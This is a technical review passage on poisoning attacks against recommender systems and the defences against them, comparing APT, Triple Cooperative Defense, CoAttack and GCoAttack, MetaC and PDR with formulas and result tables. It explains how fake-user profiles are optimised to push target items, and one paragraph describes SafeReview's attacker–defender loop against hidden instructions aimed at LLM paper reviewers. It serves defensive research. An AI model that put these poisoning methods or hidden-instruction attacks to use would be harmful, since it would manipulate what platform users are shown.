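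The formula for this estimate requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction around $\theta^*$, since otherwise $H$ has no inverse. Matrix factorisation doesn't meet this requirement, because rotating all the embeddings together changes none of the scores and so leaves the loss flat in those directions. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of $H$, but the estimate then depends on that constant. $H$ is also very large in recommenders. A model with embeddings of length 128 for the 6,040 users and 3,706 films of MovieLens-1M has about 1.25 million parameters, so $H$ would have more than 1.5 trillion entries. Practical methods therefore approximate the product with $H^{-1}$ without writing out the matrix. *Influential Exemplar Replay* identifies heavy computation and instability as obstacles in large recommenders and proposes a one-step estimate instead.

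### The robustness theorem

Wu and colleagues prove that APT can raise what they call the upper bound of poisoning robustness. They describe this as the first theoretical proof that adversarial training makes recommenders more robust.

In the film example, an attacker facing 100 genuine ratings needs 34 fake five-star ratings to move the average from 3 to 3.5 stars. If the defender has added 50 users who rate the film 3, the attacker needs 50. The number of fake accounts required grows in proportion to the number of users who agree with the genuine average. This assumes that the added users rate as genuine users would, but their ratings are learned from data that may be poisoned.

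Raising an upper bound on robustness makes more robustness possible but does not guarantee that a particular model becomes more robust. An operator would learn more from a lower bound, such as a number of fake accounts below which no attacker could get the target item onto a user's list. A proof about users who lower the training error also does not apply to minimax training, where the opponent raises that error.

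### The experiments and their yardstick

Wu and colleagues tested APT against five poisoning attacks on four datasets. They report that it improved robustness significantly more than the defences they compared it with, and that in most cases it also improved recommendation quality. The improvement in quality fits the view of APT as data augmentation, since most users have rated very few items and extra plausible ratings can help fill the gaps.

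Their yardstick, robustness improvement, measures how much of the attack's effect the defence removes. Wang and colleagues write it as

$$RI=1-\frac{HR_{defence}-HR_{origin}}{HR_{attack}-HR_{origin}}$$

The three terms are the target hit ratios of the recommender before the attack ($HR_{origin}$), after the attack without a defence ($HR_{attack}$), and after the attack with a defence ($HR_{defence}$). An improvement of 1 means that the defence cancelled the attack, and 0 means that it made no difference. If an attack raises a film's share of the lists from 0 to 90 per cent and the defence cuts that to 30 per cent, the improvement is 0.67. *Robust Recommender System* prints the formula with a different denominator, $HR_{attack}-HR_{defence}$, which gives 0.5 in the same case and divides by zero when the defence has no effect. Figures from the two versions are not comparable.

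The measure also misleads when the attack fails. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests on FilmTrust, an average attack meant to promote the target films instead lowered their hit ratio from 0.2065 to 0.1210. Training with parameter perturbations lowered it further, to 0.1119. The formula gives this defence a score of about −0.11, as though it had helped the attacker.

*Towards Robust Recommendation* points out that operators rarely have real data containing fake users, so researchers have to generate the attacks they test against. Wu and colleagues' code covers FilmTrust, two MovieLens samples and Yelp, and it loads the fake profiles from files that the researcher prepares before training starts. The profiles therefore don't change in response to the users that APT adds. An attacker who knew about APT could run it on her own surrogate model and look for fake profiles that still work. Good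 results against profiles prepared in advance therefore don't show that APT would withstand such an adaptive attack.

The default of 50 added users is about 6 per cent of FilmTrust's 796 users but 0.3 per cent of Yelp's 14,575.

Two later papers that share an author with the APT paper tested its criticism of embedding-level training but not APT itself. Wang and colleagues compared their own defence with two kinds of parameter perturbation. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (Xu, Wu and Lian, 2023) compared its defence with APR and two robust versions of matrix factorisation. Both papers found that embedding-level training often failed against strong attacks, which supports the criticism in *Fight Fire with Fire* but leaves open how well APT works.

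In their study of the most vulnerable users, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks are more likely to affect users whom the recommender fits closely. A defence that lowers training error could therefore make some users more vulnerable. APT may not have this effect, because it can lower the average error by adding users who are easy to predict, without fitting any genuine user more closely. Comparing the error on genuine users before and after APT would show whether it fits them more closely.

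### The same tool in the attacker's hands

Attacks on recommenders used influence functions before APT appeared. In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attack*, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) used them to find the genuine users who most affect other people's recommendations, then optimised the fake ratings for that group alone. In *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) estimated how injected data would affect a simulated recommender without retraining it, then applied the result to the real target.

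*Influence-Driven Data Poisoning for Robust Recommender Systems* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2023), the journal extension of the APT paper, presents an attack called Infmix alongside the APT defence. In Infmix, a generator called Usermix needs only a few known users to produce candidate profiles that resemble real ones. An influence function then estimates how much harm each candidate would do, and the attacker injects the most harmful. APT also uses an influence function, but to choose added users who reduce the training error. The paper tests Infmix on six recommenders and four datasets. It presents the attack and the defence as separate methods, and does not describe a loop in which each improves against the other.

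Xu and colleagues later ran this attack, which they call MixInf, and MixRand, a version without the influence function. Comparing the two shows what the influence function contributes. Each attacker added about 3 per cent fake users to promote five unpopular items, and the recommenders had no defence. The figures are hit ratios for the target items in top-50 lists on MovieLens-1M and top-500 lists on Yelp.

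| Recommender | MovieLens-1M: with influence | MovieLens-1M: without | Yelp: with influence | Yelp: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| AutoRec | 0.806 | 0.229 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CDAE | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| NSVD | 0.836 | 0.898 | 0.777 | 0.883 |

The influence function made a large difference in only one of the eight pairs, AutoRec on MovieLens-1M. In four others, both attacks put the target items on every list, leaving no room to improve, and in the remaining three the simpler attack did slightly better. So on undefended models, most of the attack's effect seems to come from the generator.

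The influence function makes more difference on some defended models. For APR on MovieLens-1M, the ratio was 0.995 with the influence function and 0.773 without it. For Xu and colleagues' own defence, which briefly retrains the model on a user's nearest neighbours before making recommendations to that user, the ratio was 0.564 with it and 0.042 without. The simpler attack did better against the two robust versions of matrix factorisation, reaching 1.000 on one of them, where the influence-guided attack reached 0.200. So an attack that looks redundant against an undefended recommender can be the most dangerous one against a particular defence.

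### Training on poison that really is hostile

APT's name suggests training on deliberately harmful data, which *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) does for image classifiers. The paper extends adversarial training from altered test images to poisoned training data. While the network learns, the trainer keeps making new poison and adding it to the training batches, so that the network becomes less sensitive to it. A fixed set of poison would soon be out of date as the network changed. The paper criticises earlier defences because adaptive attacks easily overcome them or because they greatly reduce accuracy, and reports that its own method withstands adaptive attacks.

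Adversarial training on poisoned data is harder for a recommender than for an image model. An image poisoner can make tiny changes to the pixels of existing training images, using the gradient to choose the direction of each change. A recommender's trainer would have to create entire users with whole-star ratings, work out what the model would recommend after learning from them, and repeat both steps every few updates. Influence functions reduce the computation needed for the second step, and Infmix uses them to avoid retraining, but their estimates are least reliable in large models.

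*Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (Liu, 2023) describes a defense more similar to APT. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern to a few training images so that the network learns to link the pattern with a class the attacker chose. Liu's defender injects her own backdoor, using a pattern called a stamp. This backdoor suppresses the attacker's on poisoned images and leaves clean images unaffected. As in APT, the defender poisons her own data to protect the model. Liu calls the defender's backdoor "non-adversarial", a term that also fits APT's added users.

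## Optimising the attack against a model that defends itself

Wu and colleagues did not test APT against an attacker who had studied it, and much of the research on poisoning leaves the same gap. In their survey of attacks and defences, Wang and colleagues observe that researchers on both sides assume a hypothetical adversary, usually a fairly limited one. They attribute this to the circumstances of the research rather than to bias, since new attacks and defences appear at the same time and there is little news of what attackers can currently do. The modelled adversary therefore tends to lag behind real ones. They recommend studying attack and defence together, because progress on one side then forces progress on the other, but they do not measure the error that comes from studying them apart.

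Wang and colleagues, in their paper on cooperative training, offer a more specific explanation, that attacks fail because researchers optimise them against recommenders with no defence and then test them against defended ones. An attack that looks weak in such a test might only be badly prepared. They propose optimising the attack while the defence is running.

Researchers do not always assume a weak attacker. *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Its attacker knows all the data and the recommendation algorithm, and is limited only in the number of fake users and the number of ratings per user. Some attack papers also test their attacks against defences, such as *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), which uses three,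 including APT.

A simulated attacker can be weak for reasons other than not knowing the defence. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) also warns that researchers may overestimate robustness, but on the grounds that existing attacks are impractical, partly because their fake users are easy to detect. Optimising an attack against a defended model would not by itself make the fake users look more natural.

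### Why separate study overstates robustness

Part of the argument for joint study is a matter of logic. Let $S(a,d)$ be the target hit ratio that attack $a$ achieves against defence $d$, and let $d_0$ stand for having no defence. A researcher who works only on attacks looks for

$$a_0=\arg\max_a\ S(a,d_0)$$

An attacker who faces defence $d$ wants the attack that maximises $S(a,d)$ instead. If both have the same budget, then

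$$\max_a\ S(a,d)\ \ge\ S(a_0,d)$$

because $a_0$ is itself one of the attacks the attacker could choose. A test against $a_0$ therefore never makes the defence look worse than it is, and may make it look much better.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a defence deletes every account that gives five stars to a film with fewer than five ratings. Against an undefended recommender, fake users get the target film onto 30 per cent of lists by giving it five stars and 22 per cent by giving it four. A researcher who optimises against the undefended model therefore keeps only the five-star attack. When she tests the defence with it, the target hit ratio drops to zero and the defence looks perfect. An attacker who knows the rule gives four stars and still gets the film onto 22 per cent of lists.

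The inequality does not determine how big the gap is for any real defence. The size depends on whether the defence stops the damage itself or only an accidental feature of the attacks that researchers tried, such as the five stars in the example.

The operator's whole problem has two parts:

$$\min_d\ \max_a\ S(a,d)$$

Solving the inner part for a single defence shows how weak that defence is. To find a better defence, the operator also has to solve the outer part by changing the defence in response to the attack and then letting the attacker respond.

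### Triple Cooperative Defense

Wang and colleagues attack a defence they had already introduced in *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2022). They blame much of a recommender's weakness on a shortage of data. FilmTrust users have rated about 2 per cent of the films and MovieLens-1M users about 4.5 per cent, so a small group of fake users can dominate what the model learns about a film. Because collecting more genuine ratings is expensive, the defence fills in some of the missing ratings with predicted ones, which they call pseudo-labels.

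It is hard to know which predictions to trust, because a model that predicts ratings gives only the rating, while an image classifier also gives a probability. Triple Cooperative Defense uses agreement between models as a substitute for confidence. It first trains three matrix factorisation models on the recorded ratings alone. Then, in each round, it takes each model in turn and rounds the other two models' predictions for films a user has not rated to whole stars. Where the rounded predictions match, it adds that rating to the model's training data. If the other two models predict that Ben would give a film 3.2 and 2.9, the model trains on a 3. If they predict 4.4 and 4.6, the rounded ratings are 4 and 5, so it adds nothing.

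Each model takes its turn in every round. After training, the operator can use any one of the three, so the defence slows down training but not recommendation. More models would make the votes more reliable but would need more training, and Wang and colleagues settled on three as a compromise. The defence deletes no accounts, so it cannot remove a genuine user by mistake.

The 2022 paper explains why agreement between models should favour genuine ratings. Attackers find it hard to imitate the true distribution of ratings, so fake profiles deviate from the real data and lead to unstable predictions. Two models would then seldom agree on a predicted rating that came from the poison, and the added ratings would mostly strengthen the genuine pattern.

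This reasoning holds only if the three models make different mistakes, but they use the same algorithm and start from the same ratings, including the fake ones. In other fields, researchers who train several models together often give each a different part of the data. Wang and colleagues decided against this because many users have so few ratings that leaving some out would leave the model nothing to learn their embeddings from. They rely on the different pseudo-labels to keep the models different. If all three models have already learned a wrong rating from the fake accounts, they agree on it, and the defence adds it to the data many times.

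The number of added ratings can be very large. MovieLens-1M has one million genuine ratings and about 21 million empty cells. To save time, Wang and colleagues added only a fifth of the ratings on which the models agreed, but that could still be as many as four million. An attacker whose accounts equal 3 per cent of the number of users, each with an average number of ratings, contributes about 30,000.

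The first tests, in the 2022 paper, used five attacks, none designed with the defence in mind. On MovieLens-1M, an average attack put unpopular target films on 86 per cent of users' top-50 lists, and the defence cut that to 3 per cent. Recommendation quality also improved, which fits the idea that the ratings act as extra training data.

### One loss for the attack and the training

An attacker optimising her fake ratings faces the bi-level problem, because she sees their effect only after retraining the model. An earlier method, which the cooperative-training paper calls the DL attack, builds one fake user at a time and fully trains a model for each. Adding fake users equal to 3 per cent of MovieLens-1M's users therefore takes 181 complete trainings. The method also fixes each fake user before building the next, so it may miss combinations that work better together.

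CoAttack, short for Co-training Attack, handles all the fake users in one training run. The attacker has collected part of the real ratings and knows which algorithm the site uses, so she trains her own surrogate. She adds fake users whose ratings she draws at random from the distribution of real ones, and trains normally for one pass. For the remaining 39 passes she minimises the sum of two losses:

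$$\min_{R',\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{train}(R\cup R',\theta)+\mathcal{L}_{atk}(R,\theta)$$

$R$ is the real ratings she has, $R'$ the fake ones, and $\theta$ the surrogate's parameters. The training loss keeps the surrogate faithful to the ratings. The attack loss measures how far the target film *t* is from getting onto each user's list:

$$\mathcal{L}_{atk}=\sum_{u}\max\Big\{\min_{i\in L_u}\log h(u,i)-\log h(u,t),\ -\kappa\Big\}$$

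Here $h(u,i)$ is the predicted rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $L_u$ is the user's current top-*k* list. A lower loss is better for the attacker, whereas in the survey's bi-level formula a higher value is better. Suppose the last film on Ben's list has a predicted rating of 0.80 and the target film has 0.50. With natural logarithms, Ben contributes 0.47 to the loss. When the target reaches 0.80 he contributes 0, and when it reaches 0.98 he contributes −0.2. Wang and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.2, so raising the rating further gains the attacker nothing from Ben, and the optimisation concentrates on users who do not yet have the film on their lists.

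When training ends, the surrogate fits the ratings fairly well and also recommends the target film. The attacker takes its predicted ratings for each fake user, keeps the films with the highest ones, up to her limit, rounds the ratings to whole stars, and submits them to the real site.

CoAttack saves time by letting the attack loss change the surrogate's embeddings directly, whereas a real attacker can only submit ratings. The surrogate may therefore recommend the target film because the attack loss pulled the film's embedding towards users, and experiments are needed to show whether the final fake ratings can produce the same result on another model. The written objective also lets the fake ratings change during training, while the printed algorithm keeps the random starting ratings in the data until the end and then replaces them.

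### Adding the defence to the attacker's model

GCoAttack, the game-based version, replaces the attacker's single surrogate with three models trained under Triple Cooperative Defense. In each round, and for each model, the algorithm adds the ratings the other two agree on, then minimises the same sum of training loss and attack loss. At the end, the attacker takes the fake profiles from one of the three models. Wang and colleagues found that the choice of model made little difference.

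The added ratings should make the attack harder, since they pull the models back towards the tastes of genuine users while the attack loss pulls them towards the target. Wang and colleagues expect profiles found under this resistance to be stronger everywhere, and conclude from their results that "more stringent environments give rise to more potent attacks".

### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues used FilmTrust, MovieLens-1M and MovieLens-100K, which has 943 users and 1,682 films. The recommender was matrix factorisation with embeddings of length 128. The attacker knew 40 per cent of the ratings and added 3 per cent fake users, which is 24 accounts on FilmTrust. The attacker promoted five target films, chosen either at random or from films with fewer than five ratings. Each figure is the target hit ratio for top-50 lists, averaged over 30 runs.

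For random films on FilmTrust, the target hit ratio was 0.21 before any attack. CoAttack raised it to 0.64 and GCoAttack to 0.86. Embedding-level training reduced GCoAttack's result only to 0.84, with a small noise limit that Wang and colleagues chose because more noise harmed recommendation quality. Triple Cooperative Defense reduced it to 0.17, slightly below its value before the attack.

FilmTrust is the smallest dataset, and the defence did much worse on the largest. The table compares the two attacks on all three.

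| Dataset and target films | No attack | CoAttack, no defence | GCoAttack, no defence | CoAttack, triple defence | GCoAttack, triple defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust, random | 0.207 | 0.644 | 0.858 | 0.169 | 0.172 |
| FilmTrust, unpopular | 0.000 | 0.443 | 0.726 | 0.012 | 0.036 |
| MovieLens-100K, random | 0.054 | 0.428 | 0.501 | 0.098 | 0.103 |
| MovieLens-100K, unpopular | 0.000 | 0.898 | 0.987 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
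| MovieLens-1M, random | 0.000 | 0.248 | 0.300 | 0.359 | 0.366 |
| MovieLens-1M, unpopular | 0.000 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.805 | 0.864 |

On MovieLens-1M, Triple Cooperative Defense left unpopular target films on 86 per cent of lists, and for random films it made GCoAttack more successful, raising its hit ratio from 0.27 to 0.37 in the paper's comparison of defences. The 0.27 matches the result for an attacker who knows only 20 per cent of the ratings. The figure for 40 per cent is 0.30, so the defence raised the hit ratio in either case. The FilmTrust results contain similar slips, with the undefended figures for several of the older attacks one column out of place. The columns for CoAttack and GCoAttack agree with the rest of the paper.

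Wang and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the agreement rule may account for it. CoAttack takes its fake ratings from the predictions of a matrix factorisation model, so another matrix factorisation model should fit them easily. The three models would then learn the same wrong ratings and pass them to one another as pseudo-labels. If so, the defence's premise that fake profiles lead to unstable predictions holds for older attacks but not for CoAttack. The problem does not seem to occur on smaller datasets. The reason is unclear, but it may matter that MovieLens-1M was the only dataset on which the defence used a fifth of the agreed ratings.

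These results are good evidence that weak attacks had led researchers to overestimate the defence. In 2022 it looked almost perfect on MovieLens-1M, with ratios of about 0.03 for unpopular films. The cooperative-training paper repeats that result for the same five attacks, then finds two attacks that leave the ratio above 0.8. The averages hide this change, because both papers report that the defence cuts the impact of attacks by over 88 per cent on random films and over 82 per cent on unpopular ones.

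The ranking of attacks on undefended models was also a poor guide to their ranking under a defence. AUSH, an older attack in which one neural network produces fake profiles while another is trained to tell them from real ones, reached 0.317 on random MovieLens-1M films without a defence, better than GCoAttack's 0.300. Under Triple Cooperative Defense, AUSH fell to 0.005 while GCoAttack rose to 0.366.

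But CoAttack also beat the defence on MovieLens-1M, though its attacker never trained against that defence. Joint optimisation can explain only the difference between CoAttack and GCoAttack. Against the triple defence, which GCoAttack was built to beat, that difference is very small in most rows. It is 0.003 on FilmTrust and 0.007 on MovieLens-1M for random films, and the largest is 0.06. Against undefended models GCoAttack is often far ahead, by 0.21 and 0.28 on FilmTrust. If the attack had learned to get around the defence, one would expect its lead to be larger against defended models than against undefended ones.

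A simpler explanation is that the added ratings give the attacker a better surrogate. She knows only part of the data, and the pseudo-labels fill some of the gaps. They also improve the operator's recommendations. On MovieLens-100K, a model trained with Triple Cooperative Defense while under GCoAttack placed users' hidden choices in the top 50 about 31 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for an ordinary, unattacked model. A surrogate that predicts real users' tastes better should also produce fake profiles that work better on the real site. GCoAttack keeps its lead when the attacker knows all the ratings, but pseudo-labels could still help there because most user-item pairs have no rating.

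An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving CoAttack the same kind of pseudo-labels, but from models trained without the attack loss. The attacker would then have the extra data but no running defence to work against. If this version did as well as GCoAttack, the gain would come from the data. Wang and colleagues did not run this test.

### Choosing a defence against its worst attack

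The MovieLens-1M results also illustrate choosing a defence by its worst case. The table gives the three most important attacks for random target films. The undefended figures are for an attacker who knows 40 per cent of the ratings.

| Attack | No defence | Embedding-level training | Triple defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUSH | 0.317 | 0.060 | 0.005 |
| CoAttack | 0.248 | 0.162 | 0.359 |
| GCoAttack | 0.300 | 0.184 | 0.366 |
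| Worst of the eight attacks tested | 0.317 | 0.184 | 0.366 |

An operator who expected only AUSH would choose the triple defence. One who prepared for the worst of the eight attacks would choose embedding-level training, because the triple defence would leave her slightly worse off than no defence. For unpopular films the triple defence is the better choice, but neither is much use, since GCoAttack still reaches 0.864 against the triple defence and 0.997 against embedding-level training.

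Even this comparison is unfair to the triple defence, because GCoAttack was optimised against a model of that defence, while nobody optimised an attack against embedding-level training. The 0.184 is therefore only a lower limit on what a well-prepared attacker could achieve. The underestimation argument applies to every column of the table, and an operator who switched to the defence with the lowest figure could expect attackers to target it next.

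### Whether this is a game

Wang and colleagues describe the attacker and the defence as players in a zero-sum game, where the defender would try to minimise the attacker's success. GCoAttack's algorithm contains no such defender. All three models minimise the training loss plus the attack loss, so the same embeddings serve both the attacker and the defender. The attack loss rewards each model for recommending the target film, and no term in the objective penalises it for doing so.

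Only the pseudo-labels help the defence in this loop, and they come from models that the attack loss has already changed. Two of these models may agree on a high rating for the target and pass it to the third. The rule for producing pseudo-labels also stays the same however strong the attack becomes. Once the attacker has her profiles, Wang and colleagues train a fresh copy of Triple Cooperative Defense on the poisoned data with the same rule. They therefore adapt the attack to the defence once but never change the defence in response.

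*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes attack–defence co-evolution as a feedback loop in which newly found attacks change how the defender trains, and the improved defence changes which later attacks succeed. The two sides may use quite different methods. GCoAttack includes only one direction of this loop, the effect of the defence on the attack.

Other methods at least give the attacker and defender separate aims. Xian and colleagues train recommenders against altered images and product descriptions. As in APR, they alternate between an attacking phase that raises the perturbed ranking loss and a defending phase that lowers it. But their attacker still starts from scratch each time, and it changes item features instead of adding accounts.

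*SafeReview* (2026) comes closer to a full loop, in a different field. It protects language models that review scientific papers from instructions hidden in the papers. In round *t*, it trains an attacker $\mathcal{A}_t$ against the current reviewer $\mathcal{R}_{t-1}$. Once the attacker has converged, it uses that attacker to generate a fresh set of hidden instructions and trains the next reviewer, $\mathcal{R}_t$, on them. Attacks from earlier in the attacker's training would be weaker and would understate its final strength. The paper compares this loop with training a reviewer once on a fixed set of attacks, and reports that attacks aimed at that reviewer's weaknesses can get past it.

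In a similar loop for recommenders, the attacker would first optimise fake profiles against Triple Cooperative Defense. The operator would then change the defence, for instance by requiring more models to agree or by not adding ratings for films that few people have rated. The attacker would then optimise again. Each round would require creating a new attack and retraining several models. Wang and colleagues leave for future work whether a game between attack and defence could also strengthen the defence.

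### Playing towards an equilibrium

The loop could stop when neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) instead treats poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes the best response. The poisoner leads by choosing the data, anticipating how the operator will respond when training on it. The paper contrasts this with a Nash equilibrium in which both players move at once. It notes that work from 2004 defined its game by a Nash equilibrium but had the attacker alter the data against a fixed model. GCoAttack also runs an algorithm that doesn't fully match the game it describes.

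An exact equilibrium is usually too hard to compute. The R2T2 framework, introduced in *Recursive Reasoning-Based Training-Time Adversarial Machine Learning* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2022), approximates one with an idea from the study of how people play games. A level-0 player does nothing, and a player at any higher level makes the best response to an opponent one level below. A level-1 attacker thus plans for a model with no defence, and a level-2 attacker plans for a level-1 defender.

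On this scale, an attack optimised against an undefended recommender is at level 1, and the underestimation argument is an objection to stopping at that level. Chen and colleagues also put standard adversarial training at level 1, because its simulated attacker assumes that no defender will respond.

Their own setting is image classification. The attacker intercepts each batch of training images and changes every image slightly, within a fixed limit. The defender then changes the images again before the model trains on them. After one training step, they compare the model's error on a set of clean images with its error before the step. The attacker wants the error to rise and the defender wants it to fall:

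$$U_t=\sum_{z\in D_{val}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\theta_{t+1}}(z)-\mathcal{L}_{\theta_t}(z)\big]$$

Here $D_{val}$ is the set of clean images and $\theta_{t+1}$ is the model's parameters after the step. Unlike in GCoAttack, both players optimise the same quantity with opposite signs. A level-*k* player may use derivatives of up to order *k*, so a higher-level player predicts its opponent's response more accurately but needs much more computation. Planning over all of training would be too hard, so each player looks only one step ahead.

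In a small regression problem, Chen and colleagues could compute the best strategies exactly, and those from level 2 upwards were equilibrium strategies. The final error was 0.0123 when both players were at the same level (0, 1 or 2). A level 1 attacker facing an undefended model raised the error to 0.0138, and a level 1 defender facing no attack lowered it to 0.0109. A player gained by being ahead, but the advantage disappeared when the opponent caught up.

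They then trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows accuracy on clean test images, in per cent.

| | Defender level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker level 0 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 74.0 | 75.4 |
| Attacker level 1 | 17.1 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.3 |
| Attacker level 2 | 14.9 | 51.1 | 53.5 | 55.9 |
| Attacker level 4 | 12.8 | 48.6 | 52.1 | 55.3 |

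The level-1 defence raised accuracy under the level-1 attack from 17.1 to 55.3 per cent. But a level-2 attacker, who plans for that defence, lowers accuracy to 51.1 per cent, and a level-4 attacker lowers it to 48.6. A researcher who ignored the attacker's response would therefore overestimate accuracy by 4 to 7 points, much less than the 38 points the defence gained.

Part of that error arises because second derivatives improve the attack in general, not because the attacker anticipates the defence. Even against no defence, the level-2 attacker did 2.2 points better than the level-1 attacker. The results also vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of 4 points when both sides were at level 1. Accuracy was 55.3 per cent with both sides at level 4, the same as at level 1.

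This experiment tests the argument for joint study better than GCoAttack does, because each side responds to the other. It supports a modest version of the argument, that planning for the opponent's response helps, but by less at each successive level. It is uncertain how far this applies to recommenders. The attacker in R2T2 can change every training image slightly, whereas a recommender's attacker adds a few accounts and can fill them as she likes. The defender also had 5,000 images that she knew to be clean, but an operator who suspects fake accounts rarely has ratings she can trust as much.

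## Defences that do not simulate an attacker

Optimising an attack and a defence against each other takes many rounds of retraining and tests the defence only against attacks the operator thought to simulate. Some researchers therefore leave the simulated attacker out of training. An operator can look for fake accounts and discount them, correct the model just before it recommends something, or prove a limit on the damage that any attacker with a given number of accounts could do. These defences still depend on assumptions about the attacker, such as how many accounts it controls.

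### Weighting users by how genuine they look

In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe detectors that need no labelled examples. Some group accounts by behaviour and flag the groups that stand out, while others score each account on how likely it is to be malicious. An operator who deletes every flagged account also loses the ratings of the genuine users among them.

*GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces GraphRfi, which trains a recommender and a fraud detector together. It keeps every account but gives doubtful ones less influence. Each user's embedding starts as a list of behavioural statistics, such as how varied their ratings are, how many days separate the first from the last, and how many readers found their reviews helpful. A graph network then adds information from the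 items the user rated, and the recommender predicts ratings from the result. The detector is a set of five small decision trees. It takes the user's embedding and the recommender's average squared error on that user's ratings, which should be lower for genuine users.

Both parts share one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{(u,i)\in\mathcal{E}}P_u\,(\hat r_{ui}-r_{ui})^2\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\ln P(y_u)$$

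$\mathcal{E}$ is the set of recorded ratings, $r_{ui}$ is a rating and $\hat r_{ui}$ its prediction. $P_u$ is the detector's probability that user *u* is genuine, and $P(y_u)$ is the probability it gives to the user's label. If an account gives 5 stars to a product for which the model predicts 2, the squared error is 9. This adds 8.1 to the sum if the detector gives the account a 90 per cent probability of being genuine, and 0.9 if it gives 10 per cent. The detector could therefore shrink the first term by giving every account a low probability of being genuine, and only the labels in the second term prevent this.

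Zhang and colleagues tested GraphRfi on reviews from Yelp and Amazon, with fraudsters making up 30 per cent of the users. They trained the detector on 80 per cent of the labelled users. Among the remaining Yelp users, it caught 99.2 per cent of the fraudsters, and 98.9 per cent of the users it flagged were fraudsters. GraphRfi's rating error on Yelp was 0.8 per cent lower than that of matrix factorisation with no fraudsters in the training data, and 15.5 per cent lower with all of them included. The Amazon detection scores are less informative because Zhang and colleagues labelled users by the share of helpful votes on their reviews, which is also one of the detector's inputs.

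### What happens when the labels are wrong

In practice, an operator's labels usually come from an earlier detector that misses some fake accounts and so labels them genuine. *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* tests GraphRfi with such labels. In its experiments, the operator correctly labels 30 per cent of the injected users as fake. GraphRfi's detector continues to rate those users as suspicious, but it rates the other 70 per cent as less and less suspicious during training, until they look about as trustworthy as genuine users. This happens because the second term of the loss rewards agreement with the labels. Deleting the correctly labelled 30 per cent sometimes worked worse than keeping them, because the detector lost its examples of the attack.

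The same paper introduces an attack, MetaC, which approximately solves the bi-level problem for an attacker who knows the data and the algorithm. It trains the recommender for a hundred steps, adjusts the fake ratings in the direction that raises the target items, and repeats. At the end, it keeps only 15 ratings per fake user. The training loss printed for the attack leaves out the fraud detector, so MetaC does not optimize its accounts to look genuine. This is hardly necessary, because most of them are labelled genuine.

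MetaC is also a strong attack on recommenders without a detector. One test used Yelp reviews of 201 Chicago restaurants and hotels by 38,063 people, and added fake users equal to 1 per cent of the number of real ones. Under matrix factorisation, MetaC raised the target hit ratio for top-50 lists from 0.389 to 0.929, while the best of five older attacks raised it to 0.776. On Amazon film reviews, MetaC raised the ratio from 0.200 to 0.957, while the best older attack raised it to 0.507.

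The paper's own defence, the Posterior-Detection Recommender (PDR), allows for labels that may be wrong. It gives accounts labelled genuine a 20 per cent starting probability of being fake, and accounts labelled fake a 99 per cent probability. A neural network then estimates each user's true status from the ratings, and this estimate sets the user's weight in training. When the network is confident, PDR also moves the starting probability towards the estimate. For example, if the network estimates a 90 per cent chance that an account labelled genuine is fake, one update raises the starting probability from 20 to 23.5 per cent.

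The table shows target hit ratios for top-10 lists under matrix factorisation, with 1 per cent fake users. PoisonT is an older attack that adds fake users one at a time. The "fixed labels" column is for a detector that assumes its labels are correct, as GraphRfi's does.

| Dataset and attack | No attack | No defence | Fixed labels | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, PoisonT | 0.214 | 0.302 | 0.265 | 0.252 |
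| Yelp, MetaC | 0.214 | 0.701 | 0.339 | 0.309 |
| Amazon, PoisonT | 0.183 | 0.352 | 0.282 | 0.200 |
| Amazon, MetaC | 0.183 | 0.606 | 0.563 | 0.539 |

On Yelp, most of the protection against MetaC comes from having a detector, and doubting the labels adds only 0.03. On Amazon, doubting the labels almost cancels the effect of PoisonT but does little against MetaC, which still puts the target items on more than half of the lists.

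This exchange is one round, done by hand, of the cycle that supporters of joint study ask for. It supports their claim that weak attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, since a researcher who tested PDR on Amazon with PoisonT alone would have reported near-complete success. It gives less support for optimising the two sides together. GraphRfi would treat any fake account labelled genuine as trustworthy, whatever its ratings, so the improvement in PDR came from working out why the detector failed. The cycle also didn't include an attack optimised against PDR. MetaC's fake users were optimised against recommenders without it, so an attacker who knew about PDR could achieve at least 0.539 with the same budget.

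Detection assumes that fake accounts differ from genuine ones in ways the operator can measure, and PDR also requires the operator to recognise some fake accounts beforehand. Attackers can work against both conditions. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists two attacks, RecUP and GSA-GANs, that use current detectors to check whether their fake users would pass. Someone who favours minimax training would object that nothing in the recommender resists an account once it passes the detector. The PDR paper describes the two approaches as complementary, and an operator could apply minimax training to a recommender that already weights its users.

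### Retraining the model for each user

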